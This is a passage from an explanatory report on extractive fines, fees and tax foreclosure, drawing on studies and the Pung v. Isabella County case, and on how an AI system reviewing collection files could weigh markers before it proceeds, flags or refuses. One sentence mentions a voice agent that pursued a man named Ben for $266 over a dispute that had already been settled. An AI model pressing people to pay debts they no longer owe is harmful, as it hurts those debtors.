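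The researchers recruited 606 people with public defenders who had been convicted of misdemeanours. After sentencing, they randomly chose 295 and paid the court and the district attorney a negotiated sum to cancel all the fines and fees those people owed in the county, including old debts. The other 311 got no relief. New court fees averaged $725 a person, and older cases added an average of $1,780. The experiment comes close to the counterfactual test because it shows what happens to similar people when their debt is cancelled at the start.

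After a year, debt relief had made no detectable difference to new criminal charges, convictions or jail bookings. But the group without relief faced more warrants, extra court debt, seized tax refunds and calls from private collectors. Collection recovered less than 5% of what they owed. Only 22% had paid anything, and the median payment among those who paid was $100, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center.

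Bing, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *The long-term impact of debt relief for indigent defendants*, followed the same people for 44 months.

| Outcome after 44 months | Without relief | Effect of relief |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant on the original case | 46% | About 30 points lower |
| Warrant on any case in the county | 73% | 18 points lower |
| Jail booking | 65% | 10 points lower |
| Debt with a private collector | 41% | 26 points lower |
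| New court debt added | 78% | 15 points lower |
| New criminal charge | 46% | No significant effect |
| New conviction | 40% | No significant effect |

The difference in jail bookings appeared only after about 21 months. Oklahoma County delays nonpayment warrants for two years for people on payment plans, so a one-year study was too short to detect the difference. Since new charges were about as common in both groups, the extra jailings seem to come from unpaid debt rather than new crimes.

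The experiment cancelled whole debts, so it can't isolate the effect of a late fee or a commission. Oklahoma's enforcement was also harsh compared with that of states that have since reformed. And 59% of participants had debts in other counties that the researchers didn't cancel, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a lack of money can lead to warrants and jail even when people's criminal behaviour is the same.

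### Nine increases in court debt

*The Impact of Criminal Financial Sanctions* (Finlay, Gross and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, gives less alarming results. It covers nine increases in fines and fees, ranging from $17 to $6,000, in Florida, Michigan, North Carolina, Texas and Wisconsin. Most applied from a fixed conviction date, so the researchers could compare people convicted shortly before and shortly after it. They linked court records to tax and census data and followed most groups for ten years.

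The increases added an average of $492, more than doubling what people owed. They had no detectable effect on convictions or earnings. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average loss of more than $391 a year in earnings, or a rise of more than about 0.01 convictions a year. In their 2023 working paper, Finlay and colleagues also found no change in housing costs, commuting by car or reported mental difficulties. Convictions did rise slightly in two groups, by 5.9% among people over 30 and by 4.7% among the quarter with the lowest predicted income.

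Tyler Giles had earlier studied one of the nine increases, a $200 DNA fee in Milwaukee County, and concluded that it raised reoffending. Finlay and colleagues reproduced his result but disagreed with his conclusion. They also point out that the one-year results from Oklahoma are imprecise. The effect of debt relief on convictions could be anything from a 37% fall to a 35% rise.

These findings count against the claim that larger court debts usually wreck people's finances. They are also hard to reconcile with *The Cost We No Longer Pay*, in which Patil and White (2026) estimate for the Fines and Fees Justice Center that reforms the center led or supported gave people $37.5 billion in relief. About $34.3 billion of that is earnings that people supposedly regained or kept because they could drive. Several of the places that Finlay and colleagues studied suspended licences, yet average earnings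 didn't fall there. An average could hide severe losses for a few drivers, but an estimate of total earnings depends on the average.

The two studies can be reconciled. Someone who can't pay $450 can't pay $940 either and may face the same warrant in both cases, so raising the debt might change little, whereas clearing it removes the reason for the warrant. A few nights in jail also wouldn't necessarily show up as a conviction or a lower annual income. A system checking a file should therefore count the sanctions that have happened or are about to happen, and not assume that every court debt does lasting damage.

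### Is it only the price of paying late?

A creditor can reasonably object that late payment costs it money. A city that receives $180 one year late has to do without the money in the meantime and may have to borrow. If the city's cost of capital is 4% a year, $187.20 in a year is worth the same to it as $180 today, so interest at that rate puts late and prompt payers on equal terms. Paying late with this interest may even help the debtor, since a payday loan to settle the bill on time would cost far more. This interest shouldn't count as a penalty, even though the counterfactual test identifies it as one.

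Creditors can defend late fees as they defend costly enforcement, by arguing that the fees keep other people paying on time. Bannon and colleagues accept that states may give people who can pay a reason to do so. The evidence from people who can't pay is discouraging. The Oklahoma court recovered very little, and Finlay and colleagues saw no rise in payments after the increases, though they had payment data for only three of the nine. But neither study tested whether fear of a late fee makes people with money pay on time. In Texas, Bing, Pettit and Slavinski (2022) found that most defendants in low-level cases readily pay and close their case, and some of them may do so because paying late costs more.

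Here too, the defence covers only people who could have paid. In the 2010 survey, only Texas exempted people who couldn't afford their debt from the added collection fee. Such exemptions invite false claims and take staff time to check, but courts can ask about people's means on a large scale. South Dakota trained court staff to impose only fines that defendants could reasonably pay. *Who benefits from criminal legal reform?* (Mauri, Nicosia and Kilmer, 2024) found across 34,700 convictions that fines became less common afterwards, but it doesn't show how accurately staff judged what people could afford.

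A system can check whether a charge reflects the cost of delay by calculating it for someone who pays a day after the deadline and someone who pays a year after. Interest grows with both time and the amount owed, but Michigan's 20% late fee on a $180 debt was $36 on day 57 and still $36 a year later. A charge that doesn't grow with time can be fair if it covers something the creditor did once, such as setting up a payment plan, but then it shouldn't rise with the size of the debt. Licence suspension always fails the test because it brings in no money to cover the creditor's costs.

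Even fair interest can trap someone who owes enough. In Protect Borrowers' *Making Government Work by Ending Predatory Debt Collection* (2026), a campaign group proposes that New York City limit payments on municipal fines to 2% of net monthly income for the poorest households, and suspend interest during the plan. On the $180 ticket, suspending interest would save the low-paid driver about $4. But suppose she owed $4,500 in fines and the city charged 8%:

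$$\frac{0.08 \times 4{,}500}{12} = 30.$$

Her whole monthly payment would go to interest, so she would still owe $4,500 after ten years. If the city's cost of capital is 8%, that interest would equal its cost of waiting for the money. A system that sets up payment plans should therefore calculate the final payment date before offering a plan, and refer any plan that would never pay off the debt to someone who can waive interest or reduce the debt.

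## Regressive incidence

A charge can have regressive incidence, taking a larger share of income from poorer payers than from richer ones, even if everyone pays on time. Suppose two drivers each pay the $180 traffic bill on time. The bill takes 12% of the month's income from a driver who takes home $1,500 a month, and 2.4% from one who takes home $7,500.

A poverty penalty, such as the $119 in late charges on the $299 bill, makes the poorer payer owe a larger sum. Even if a court abolished all its late charges, the remaining $180 bill would still be regressive.

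### Who gets the bill and who bears it

The legal incidence of a charge falls on whoever the law requires to pay it, and its economic incidence falls on whoever ends up poorer because of it. If a county raises a landlord's property tax by $600 a year and the landlord responds by raising the rent by $400 a year, the tenant bears two-thirds of the increase even though the landlord legally owes all of it.

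House prices can shift a tax burden onto someone who no longer owns the house. Schleicher (2025), in *Your House Is Worth More Than They Think*, applies this to counties that overvalue cheaper homes for tax purposes. Suppose the error adds $300 a year to the tax on one home. A buyer who expects it to last and discounts future costs at 5% a year will offer $300 / 0.05 = $6,000 less. The lower price compensates the buyer, so the loss falls on the person who owned the home when the error began. Schleicher notes that studies usually find only part of a tax reflected in prices, but still thinks the overvaluation is probably regressive. The discount also doesn't help the buyer much when the bill arrives, because the extra $300 must still be paid in cash every year.

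A fine is harder to pass on, though relatives sometimes share the cost. *How Fines and Fees Impact Family Well-Being* (Boddupalli, Nembhard and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15% of people with fines or fees borrowed from family or friends to pay them.

### The Suits index

Economists use the Suits index to summarise how a charge falls across a whole population. It compares each group's share of the charge with its share of income. Suppose four drivers each pay $180. List them from poorest to richest and add up the shares:

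| Monthly income | Cumulative share of income | Cumulative share of the charge |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 10% | 25% |
| $3,000 | 30% | 50% |
| $3,000 | 50% | 75% |
| $7,500 | 100% | 100% |

Now plot the share of the charge against the share of income. A charge that took the same percentage from everyone would give a straight diagonal line, with an area of 0.5 beneath it. The $180 charge gives a line above the diagonal, because the poorer drivers pay more than their share of income. To find the area under it, multiply the width of each step by its average height:

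$$L = 0.1 \times 0.125 + 0.2 \times 0.375 + 0.2 \times 0.625 + 0.5 \times 0.875 = 0.65.$$

$$\text{Suits index} = 1 - \frac{0.65}{0.5} = -0.30.$$

A negative index means the charge is regressive, zero means it is proportional, and a positive index means it takes a larger share from richer people. The index ranges from −1, where the poorest person pays everything, to +1, where the richest does.

The index doesn't depend on the size of the charge. If each driver paid $1 instead of $180, it would still be −0.30, so a trivial fee and a ruinous one can have the same score. The index also doesn't account for what the money buys. If the city spent the $720 on services worth $180 to each driver, nobody would be worse off, but the index would be the same. If it spent all the money on a clinic that only the poorest driver used, she would gain $540 overall from a charge that is clearly regressive by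 the index.

### Speeding fines and unpaid bills

Even a small fine can leave some people unable to pay other bills. Mello (2024), in *Fines and Financial Wellbeing*, linked Florida traffic records to the credit reports of about 526,000 drivers ticketed for speeding between 2011 and 2015. He compared drivers who had just received a ticket with others who would get one later. Fines averaging $195 increased unpaid bills in collection by $34 per driver. The effect varied with income and with access to credit:

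| | Less than $200 of unused card credit | At least $200 of unused card credit |
|---|---|---|
| Income below the median (about $31,000) | $49 | $20 |
| Income above the median | $32 | $13 |

Low-income drivers fared worse in both columns, which supports the worry about regressive charges. But higher-income drivers without credit seem to have had more trouble than low-income drivers with credit, so income alone is an imperfect guide to who will struggle with a bill.

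Mello also found that drivers' borrowing limits were about $330 lower after three years, and that fewer drivers appeared in the payroll records of a group of large employers. He estimates the resulting loss in earnings at about $300 a year, but this is a rough figure because the records cover at most a quarter of Florida's jobs. It is consistent with Finlay and colleagues' finding that larger court debts have no detectable effect on earnings, because a loss of that size is just inside the range they couldn't rule out. The people they studied also had criminal convictions, so their earnings may already have suffered.

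How regressive a fine is also depends on who gets it. Residents of Florida's poorest neighbourhoods received about twice as many traffic citations overall as residents of the least poor. They received fewer speeding citations, though the gap was smaller. A $195 fine for a broken tail light and a $195 fine for speeding could therefore have quite different Suits indices.

### What people report in surveys

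In a nationally representative survey of 7,821 American adults under 65 from December 2023, Boddupalli and colleagues found that fines and fees were about equally common at every income level. Among people with family incomes below twice the federal poverty level ($60,000 for a family of four), 18% had a recent or unpaid charge in the household, compared with 17% of those above four times the poverty level. If the typical ticket costs both groups the same, it takes a larger share of the poorer group's income.

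Poorer families were more likely to have charges from courts or jails (6%, compared with 2% in the highest group). These charges were also larger than traffic or parking tickets. More than half the people who got one in the past year had to pay at least $500, compared with 6% of those who had only tickets. To pay, 32% of people with court or jail charges left other bills unpaid, compared with 10% of people who had only tickets.

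*Debt Sentence* (2023), by the Wilson Center for Science and Justice and the Fines and Fees Justice Center, reports on an online survey of 2,007 people who had owed fines or fees in the previous ten years. In the lowest income quarter, 73% said the debt had affected at least one essential, such as food, housing or health, compared with 61% in each of the middle quarters and 50% in the highest.

The difference in hardship between income groups is more believable than the overall level of hardship. Respondents were asked which aspects of their lives the charges had affected. That wording invites people to name at least one, and 98.5% did. Half of the people with household incomes above about $100,000 reported an essential hardship, which is surprising because most respondents had received only traffic tickets. The report also claims that 99% of parents had to cut back on an essential need,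 but this figure seems to include leisure and other non-essentials, since only 61% of all respondents reported an essential hardship.

### Cheap homes with high valuations

Property tax is the best-documented case of regressive charging. The law usually sets this tax as a percentage of a home's value, so owners of cheap and expensive homes in the same place should pay the same rate. But assessors often overvalue the cheap ones. Berry (2021), in *Reassessing the Property Tax*, found that, relative to sale price, assessors on average valued the cheapest tenth of homes in an area twice as highly as the most expensive tenth. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, examined 26 million sales and found that 98% of US counties had regressive assessments.

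Much of this comes from limited data. An assessor may know a home's size and age but not that the roof leaks or that the street is noisy. The model then values the home as if it were average, which is too high for a run-down house and too low for a fine one. Appeals can make assessments more regressive. In Cook County, Illinois, between 2021 and 2023, owners in the top fifth by sale price appealed four times as often as those in the bottom fifth.

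Noisy sale prices make the pattern look stronger than it is. Suppose two identical houses are each worth $200,000 and assessed at that value. One seller is in a hurry and accepts $180,000, while the other finds an eager buyer at $220,000. Compared with these prices, the assessor seems to have overvalued the first house by 11% and undervalued the second by 9%. Amornsiripanitch (2022), in *Why Are Residential Property Tax Rates Regressive?*, estimates that owners of inexpensive houses pay almost 50% higher effective rates than owners of expensive houses, but attributes a large portion of the gap to this kind of error. Berry concludes that the error can't explain the result. They disagree about the size of the problem, but both think that some of it is real and that better valuation would reduce it.

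Machine learning can reproduce the bias or help to reduce it. In *Fair Property Tax*, Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked with Cook County's assessor on a model of the type the office uses. The standard version overvalued cheaper homes relative to expensive ones, so the researchers changed the training to discourage errors that vary with price. On sales left out of training, the ratio of valuation to sale price fell by roughly 8.8% with each doubling of a home's value under the standard version, and by 4.5% under the new one. On sales from 2025, the figures were 10.3% and 6.2%. Accuracy in dollars barely changed, though one measure of percentage error rose slightly.

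These figures come from one of two training methods, and the assessor's office has added the other method to its software as an option. The study doesn't show that anyone's tax bill has changed. A home's price is also only a rough guide to its owner's income, since a retired couple can have an expensive house and a small pension. Most of the poorest people own no home.

### Finland's day fines

Finland avoids much of the regressivity of flat fines by linking the fines for more serious offences to income. A driver caught more than 20 km/h over the limit receives a number of units called day fines, which depends on the speed. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, gives the value of one unit as

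$$\text{day fine} = \frac{\text{net monthly income} - 255}{60} - 3 \times \text{number of dependents}.$$

Drivers just over the threshold usually get 10 to 12 units, and the total can't be less than €200. For someone with no dependents and 12 units:

| Net monthly income | Income-based fine | Share of income | Share taken by a flat €200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | €200 (minimum) | 20% | 20% |
| €1,500 | €249 | 17% | 13% |
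| €3,000 | €549 | 18% | 7% |
| €7,500 | €1,449 | 19% | 3% |

If the four drivers from the Suits example paid these fines instead of $180 each, the index would rise from −0.30 to about +0.02. The fines have no maximum, and in 2019 the ice hockey player Rasmus Ristolainen received one of €120,680 for speeding.

Kaila found that drivers did not slow down to stay below the threshold, even when they had a high income and a lot to lose. But drivers just above the threshold, who paid about €200 more on average, were 15% less likely to reoffend in the next six months. This deterrent effect faded within a year and came almost entirely from high earners, whose fines rose by about €500.

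Kaila then calculated that a fixed increase of €215 for everyone would reduce reoffending by the same amount as the current system, which adds about €52 for the poorest quarter of drivers and €499 for the richest. With the fixed increase, fines for the poorest quarter would rise from about 25% of a month's income to 40%. So a flat fine can be more regressive without preventing any more speeding, at least at this threshold.

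### Why it is weak evidence in a single file

A payment plan application or a wage record may show that a bill is a heavy burden for one debtor, but no amount of information about that debtor alone can show whether richer people pay a smaller share of their income.

A system can tell that a flat charge is regressive without reading the file, because a fixed sum always takes a smaller share of a larger income. This is true of passport fees, bus fares and library fines, and it would be true of the $180 bill even if the court had added nothing to the fine and collected it considerately. Regressivity therefore can't distinguish extractive flat charges from other flat charges. In the earlier example of 10,000 files, 200 of them extractive, a system that flagged every flat charge might flag all 10,000, and 98% of the flags would be false.

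The clerk who receives such a flag also can't act on it, because she can correct a balance or offer more time but can't replace the city's fines with income-based ones like Finland's. Whether the city should do so is a policy question on which people reasonably disagree.

### A tobacco tax, a congestion charge and a parking fine

A tobacco tax of $3 a pack costs someone who smokes a pack a day about $90 a month, which is 6% of a $1,500 income and 1.2% of a $7,500 income. Where poorer people smoke more, the tax is even more regressive. The argument for it is that a higher price leads some smokers to quit and some teenagers not to start, who are then healthier and don't pay the tax. Smokers who are too addicted to quit can't easily avoid the tax and just pay more. But a collection system will usually be collecting this tax from a manufacturer or wholesaler, which has probably already included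 it in its prices. Being lenient because the tax is regressive would therefore help the business, not smokers.

A congestion charge is a fee for driving into a busy area. Suppose the poorest of the four drivers sells her car and takes the bus, while the other three each pay $180 a month. The index across all four is now −0.10, though the charge is still regressive among the three who pay it. If the city spends the $540 on buses that benefit all four equally, each gets $135 in services. The poorest gains $135 and the others lose $45 each, before counting the value of clearer roads. The charge is much harder to defend for a cleaner who has to drive in at 4 a.m., when no buses run. If the rules exempt her, the system should find the exemption when it checks whether she owes the charge. If they don't, her case is a reason to change the rules, but it doesn't make the bill invalid.

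A $60 parking fine takes 4% of the lower income and 0.8% of the higher. Its defenders can say that drivers can avoid it by parking legally, and that without it a few people would block spaces everyone needs. A flat fine deters a rich driver less, but checking incomes for every $60 ticket would cost money and intrude on privacy. Even Finland charges fixed fines of €140 to €200 for minor speeding.

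Parking tickets can still do serious harm. In the interview *Episode 86*, Elizabeth Luh says that her research and a separate study by Ryan Kessler both found that parking tickets in Chicago led to more bankruptcies. Luh also worked on the largely reassuring study by Finlay and colleagues, so she doesn't always find harm. But the bankruptcies don't show whether the damage came from the original fines or from the penalties that followed. The other markers can detect those penalties, which include late fees, extra charges and lost licences.

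### When it can support another marker

Regressive incidence is useful once another marker has given a reason for concern. Suppose a system has found that a city's late fees far exceed the cost of waiting for the money. If records show that most people who pay them have low incomes, the city has a stronger reason to review those fees before fees that fall mainly on businesses. The records should contain actual incomes, and the city should also consider what the fees pay for. If an individual file documents income, the system can add, for example, that $119 in late charges took 8% of the driver's monthly income.

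Property assessments offer a more direct use, because the law requires the tax to be proportional to value. If a county has a history of overvaluing cheap homes, an unusually high valuation on a cheap home is more likely to be a mistake, and the owner is less likely to have appealed. The system should compare the valuation with recent sales before treating the tax bill as correct. A house assessed at $120,000 that sold last month for $80,000 may have been a bargain. If similar houses nearby also sell for about $80,000, there is a specific reason to doubt the assessment, and the county should check it while the owner can still appeal.

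## The five markers applied to one home foreclosure

The Pung family of Union Township, Michigan, lost a home assessed at $194,400 over a property tax charge of $2,242. In *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how much the county owed them. The officials involved do not appear to have used AI, but the opinions and court filings show what a system doing their work could have read before each step.

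### The exemption and the 2012 bill

Timothy Scott Pung bought the house in 1991. Michigan taxes a main home less than a second home, and Pung had the main-home exemption. He died in 2004. His wife lived in the house until 2008, and his son Marc lived there after her. Pung's estate remained the owner, and Timothy's uncle, Michael Pung, managed the estate.

In 2010 the township's tax assessor, Patricia DePriest, withdrew the exemption for 2007 and later years because nobody had filed a new affidavit. Michael appealed to the Michigan Tax Tribunal. On 7 March 2012 an administrative law judge ruled that the house had qualified from 2007 to 2009 because Marc and his mother had lived there and counted as owners.

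DePriest sent out the 2012 bill that December with the exemption applied, then removed it. The case's *Joint Appendix* (2025), a collection of documents from the earlier proceedings, includes her testimony that the tribunal's clerk had told her by phone that she had no right to grant the exemption. When a lawyer reminded her of the judge's ruling, she answered, "I don't care what he says". Michael learned of the extra charge when he came to pay. He paid the original bill and refused to pay the rest.

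An AI system preparing the revised bill could have read the tribunal's ruling and the original bill, and would have found only an undocumented phone call to support the change. That is a specific reason to doubt the charge, so the validity marker is met two years before the foreclosure. The ruling didn't cover 2012, but Marc still lived in the house, so the check on whether a statute allows the charge should have returned "unclear". The estate also alleges that Michigan law required DePriest to deny the exemption by 31 December. The denial notice she later produced was dated 7 February 2013, and a system with access to the statute could have compared the dates.

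### From the township to the county

The township passed the unpaid balance to the county treasurer, Steven Pickens. He testified that the county buys delinquent taxes from townships at face value and copies their computer records, which don't explain why an owner hasn't paid. The township already had its money, and the county held a claim with no record of why it was unpaid. This put the county in much the same position as a debt buyer, except that it got no discount.

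A system that read only the township's list would have had no reason to doubt it. But Pickens had received the tribunal's ruling within about a month, and he was in court with the estate over the 2010 and 2011 taxes on the same house. Searching the treasurer's files for the parcel number would have turned up both the ruling and the court case. Pickens said it would be "structurally impossible" to phone everyone on his list. A search takes much less effort than a phone call, and it would probably raise few false alarms, because few houses have a tribunal ruling.

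The Michigan Court of Appeals' *In re Petition of Isabella County Treasurer* (2017) lists the county's attempts to warn the family:

- In May and August 2013 and January 2014, it sent notices to Michael's address, but in the name of Timothy, who had been dead for almost a decade. In January it also wrote to the "current resident" of the house.
- In November 2014 Pickens visited the house and, when nobody answered, left a bright red packet on the front door.
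- In December 2014 he sent certified letters to Timothy and Michael at Michael's address. Allison Pung signed for both.
- In January 2015 the county published three newspaper notices, which gave $2,507.67 as the price of keeping the house.

That same January, the two sides argued before the Michigan Court of Appeals about the 2010 and 2011 taxes. Pickens later testified that he saw no need to mention the coming foreclosure in court, because he was already sending notices. The court ruled for the estate on 10 February. On 20 February a county judge entered a foreclosure judgment for the 2012 tax, with nobody present for the family.

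A system drafting the papers for that hearing could have read a ten-day-old appeal ruling about the same exemption on the same house. It could also have forecast the loss-to-debt ratio. If the county took the house and kept the whole price, as it later did, the ratio would be

$$\frac{194{,}400 - 2{,}242}{2{,}242} \approx 86.$$

Michael says he first heard of the foreclosure from a letter dated 2 April 2015, after the deadline for paying had passed. The judge who had ordered the foreclosure set it aside. He found that the county had followed the statute on notices, but should have realised something was wrong when Michael, who had answered every earlier decision, went silent. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that ruling in 2017. No letter had come back undelivered, and the court would not assume from Michael's silence that he hadn't received the letters.

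In February 2015, the county had met the statute's requirements, but two markers were present, doubtful validity and the forecast loss. A system could have suggested that someone call the estate's lawyer, whom Pickens already knew, without first deciding whether the notices had arrived.

### The sale and the surplus

The estate lost the house in June 2018, and Pickens evicted Marc the following April. The county sold it at auction for $76,008 and kept all the money. The buyer resold it less than 18 months later for $195,000. A federal court then ordered the county to return $73,766, the surplus over the tax debt.

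| | Revised bill, 2013 | Foreclosure judgment, 2015 | After the auction | After the refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful validity | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Add-on ratio | 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Loss-to-debt ratio | 0 | 0 (forecast: 86) | 86 | 53 |

The last loss figure is the $118,392 difference between the assessed value and the auction price, divided by the debt. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *More changes on the horizon for Michigan's property tax foreclosure process* notes that the assessed value dates from 2012, so the loss at the time of the sale may have been somewhat different. The figure also leaves out the family's legal bills and moving costs.

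The add-on ratio was low. Reason's *The Government Seized Their $195,000 Home Over a $2,242 Debt* (2026) gives the original tax as about $1,600, so penalties and interest added about 40%. The larger sum in the newspaper notices would make it 57%. The courts don't explain the difference, so a check for fee stacking would have required an itemised bill. Both figures are far below the one in *Tyler*, where late charges were nearly six times the tax. A system that looked only at late charges would have classed this debt as a fairly ordinary overdue bill.

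The county's spending is unknown, but it can't have been a good investment. The U.S. Supreme Court's judgment (2026) orders the county to pay Michael $3,949.94 in court costs, about 1.8 times the tax it collected. But the county could hardly have predicted those costs when it was preparing the foreclosure in 2014, because they come from the dispute over compensation.

The opinions show no sign of the poverty marker. Michael brought a cheque for the full amount on the original bill, and the estate paid lawyers for years, so nothing suggests that it lacked $2,242. It withheld the money because it disputed the charge. One family's file can't show regressive incidence either. A file can sometimes show that an assessor overvalued a cheap home, but this house resold for almost exactly its assessed value.

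### Did the family owe the tax?

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the Court, recounts the family's two victories over the exemption and adds, "Yet they still owed $2,241.93 in real-property taxes." Justice Clarence Thomas writes in a separate opinion that they owed nothing, because they had paid every tax due and the assessor had imposed the same unlawful charge again. He points out that the county's lawyer could not tell the Court what the assessor's reasoning had been.

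The disagreement is odd because Thomas joined the part of Alito's opinion that contains that sentence, and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined both opinions. They most likely read the sentence as background, since the case was about compensation and the Court could decide that without ruling on the tax. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also joined Alito, but Reason reports that at the hearing she compared the assessor to Inspector Javert, the policeman who hunts a bread thief in *Les Misérables*. She thought this case was worse because nobody had stolen anything.

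Both accounts could be right in a sense. The family's victories covered 2007 to 2011, and no ruling overturned the 2012 charge. Pickens testified that only the tribunal could reverse a denied exemption, and that the judge in the earlier case had expressly excluded 2012. A charge can remain collectable because nobody overturned it, even if it would have failed for the same reason as the earlier ones. The default judgments discussed earlier raise the same problem.

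An AI system in 2013 could not have determined whether the tax was actually due, but it didn't need to, because the file already contained a specific reason for doubt. Someone could have asked the tribunal to decide the question before the county took the house.

### The county's case

The county's lawyers argue in Warner Norcross + Judd's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Isabella County in Foreclosure Dispute* (2026) that property taxes pay for schools, police and roads, and that people who don't pay leave their neighbours to cover the cost. They describe Michael as someone who knowingly refused to pay despite years of reminders. Pickens had also tried to avoid a foreclosure over the earlier taxes. He testified that he offered to take the 2010 tax off his petition so that the family could return to the tribunal, but that the family's lawyer wanted a court ruling.

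The family had several ways to keep the house or its value. It could have paid the $2,242 or challenged the 2012 charge separately. Alito adds that owners in this position can often refinance, borrow against the house, or sell it themselves and keep what is left after paying the tax. He writes that the Pungs had years to do so.

The county also had a practical objection to paying market value. KSAT's *Supreme Court sides with Michigan county in a tax foreclosure case* (2026) explains that auction buyers usually have to pay in cash, which lowers the price. Alito gives the example of a $100,000 house that a county sells for $60,000 to collect $20,000 in tax. If the county owed the owner market value minus the tax, it would have to pay $80,000 and lose $20,000 on the sale. In the Pungs' case, the same rule would have cost the county about $116,000. Alito thought counties might have to give up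 tax sales, and that taxpayers who do pay might then have to pay more.

This is a strong argument about compensation but a weaker one about whether to foreclose. A county may need tax sales in general but not need this one, which was over a small sum and a doubtful charge. Thomas also rejects the idea that the county's finances should determine what the owner receives, quoting an older ruling that the measure is "the owner's loss, not the taker's gain".

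The point about avoiding the loss is harder to answer, because the working definition of "extractive" applies only to people with little power to avoid what happens to them. If Michael read the notices and still refused to pay, the estate could have saved the house for $2,242, and the case is a poor example of extraction despite the size of the loss. If he learned of the foreclosure only in April 2015, the family found out too late to save the house that way. The Michigan Court of Appeals decided that the county had done enough to inform him, but that doesn't establish that he knew.

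### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court held that courts should use the auction price to calculate the surplus guaranteed in *Tyler*. The county doesn't have to pay the difference between that price and the home's market value, at least if its sale was "fairly conducted in light of our country's history of tax sales". The Court also rejected the claim that withholding that difference was an excessive fine.

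All nine justices accepted the fairness condition, but the Court didn't define it. Both sides seemed to agree that a sham sale, or a needless delay while house prices crashed, could be unconstitutional. But the county argued that following state law was enough, while the federal government thought a sale must also be fair by historical standards. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Gorsuch and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote separately to stress that the Court had adopted neither view.

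Thomas gave the most detailed account of what fairness used to require. Officials had to try to collect from the owner's movable goods before touching the land, and then sell only as much of the land as the tax required. They also had to give proper notice and follow procedures meant to bring the price close to market value. Isabella County took the whole house without first trying to collect from movable goods, and Thomas and Gorsuch thought its conduct "likely unconstitutional". Alito answered part of this argument by pointing out that the county had sold a single modest parcel, which the family had never argued could be divided.

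The Court vacated the earlier judgment and sent the case back to the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which must first decide whether the family raised its complaints about the procedure in time. The county's lawyers say Michael never challenged how the auction was run, and they expect to win again. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled as of early October 2026.

### Why one marker cannot replace another

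The refund cut the loss-to-debt ratio from 86 to 53 but didn't make the tax any more valid. Cancelling the charge in 2013 would have prevented the whole loss. Even if the tax had been beyond dispute, taking the house would still have cost the family about 53 times the debt, and the obvious remedy would have been a less severe way to collect it. The family argued in the Supreme Court that the county could have seized money or placed a lien on the house instead.

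The two markers also differ in how often they would appear. Suppose a county forecloses on a $100,000 house over $5,000 in tax, sells it for $60,000 and returns the surplus. The owner still loses $40,000 beyond the debt, or eight times the amount owed. Almost any home foreclosure over a small tax bill has a high ratio, so a system that reported each one separately would mostly be describing the county's policy, and that report should go to whoever sets the policy. By contrast, the tribunal's ruling concerned one house, and the official handling that file could have acted on it.

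A system also cannot use the loss-to-debt ratio to avoid asking whether the debt was valid. If Thomas is right, the Pungs owed nothing, and the ratio of 53 is meaningless because it divides their loss by a debt that did not exist.

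## From markers to a decision to proceed, flag or refuse

In the Pung file, the tribunal's ruling made it more likely that the charge was wrong, and the forecast loss showed how much a mistake would cost. An AI system needs a rule for turning such findings into a single decision to proceed, flag or refuse. A poor rule will let bad claims through or hold up thousands of good ones.

### Four ways to combine the markers

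A system could act whenever it finds any one marker. This rule misses very little, but if regressive incidence counts as a marker, the system will flag every flat fee a city charges. If the system instead waited for two or three markers, it would have kept demanding $266 from Ben, the man a voice agent pursued over a settled dispute, because his case had only one marker, which was that he no longer owed the debt.

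A weighted score assigns points to each marker and triggers action when the total passes a limit. It can reflect how strong each piece of evidence is. But good results on some markers can offset a disqualifying result on another, so the score for a debt that was already settled might stay under the limit because there are no late fees. Somebody also has to decide how many dollars of late fees are as bad as collecting from the wrong person, and an auditor would have nothing to check that number against.

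In an ordered test, the reviewer checks validity first, then the charges, then the likely cost of the next step, and finally whether the debtor could have paid. As in the validity checklist, correcting an early error changes the later answers. If a reviewer decides that the agency's 30% charge on the $299 traffic bill applies only to the fine, the late charges fall from $119 to $80, and their ratio to the $180 originally due falls from 0.66 to 0.44. Regressive incidence is not part of this test because only the people who set the fees can change it.

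Passing the first step doesn't justify every way of collecting a debt, as in the case of the Pungs' house, so the system should complete every step. It should report the results in order, because cancelling an invalid debt usually makes the other remedies unnecessary.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a collector holds 10,000 accounts, of which 500 are invalid. A check catches 80% of the invalid ones and wrongly marks 10% of the rest. It produces 400 correct flags and 950 wrong ones, so

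$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{400}{400 + 950} \approx 0.30.$$

It also misses 100 invalid debts. The figures are invented, but the 5% rate of invalid debts is close to the rate Worledge and colleagues report for Los Angeles, where they say the court should never have entered 4% of default judgments.

If a second check is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, the results depend heavily on how the system combines the two.

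| Rule | Invalid debts caught | Valid debts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| Either of two independent checks | 480 | 1,805 | 21% |
| Both of two independent checks | 320 | 95 | 77% |
| Both checks, but the second repeats the first | 400 | 950 | 30% |

The last row shows why a system shouldn't simply add correlated markers. Before any check, the odds that an account is invalid are 1 to 19. A flag is eight times as likely on an invalid account as on a valid one (80% against 10%), so one flag raises the odds to 8 to 19, or about 30%. A second independent flag raises them to 64 to 19, or about 77%. If the second check only uses the same fact again, the chance is still 30%, but a score that counts both flags will put it at 77%.

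The five markers often overlap. On the $299 bill, one late fee and the surcharge that followed it can count as fee stacking, raise the add-on ratio and look like a poverty penalty. Counting markers would score that bill three points and a bill sent to the wrong person only one. The system should record which facts set off each marker and count each fact once. It should also check where the facts came from, because a balance and a payment date taken from the same spreadsheet, sold in bulk with the debts, are not independent evidence.

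Doubtful validity and a high forecast loss call for different arithmetic. The first concerns the chance of a mistake and the second its cost, so it makes more sense to multiply them. If $p$ is the chance that the debt is invalid and $L$ is what the debtor would lose, a review that would find the error is worth its price when

$$p \times L > \text{cost of the review}.$$

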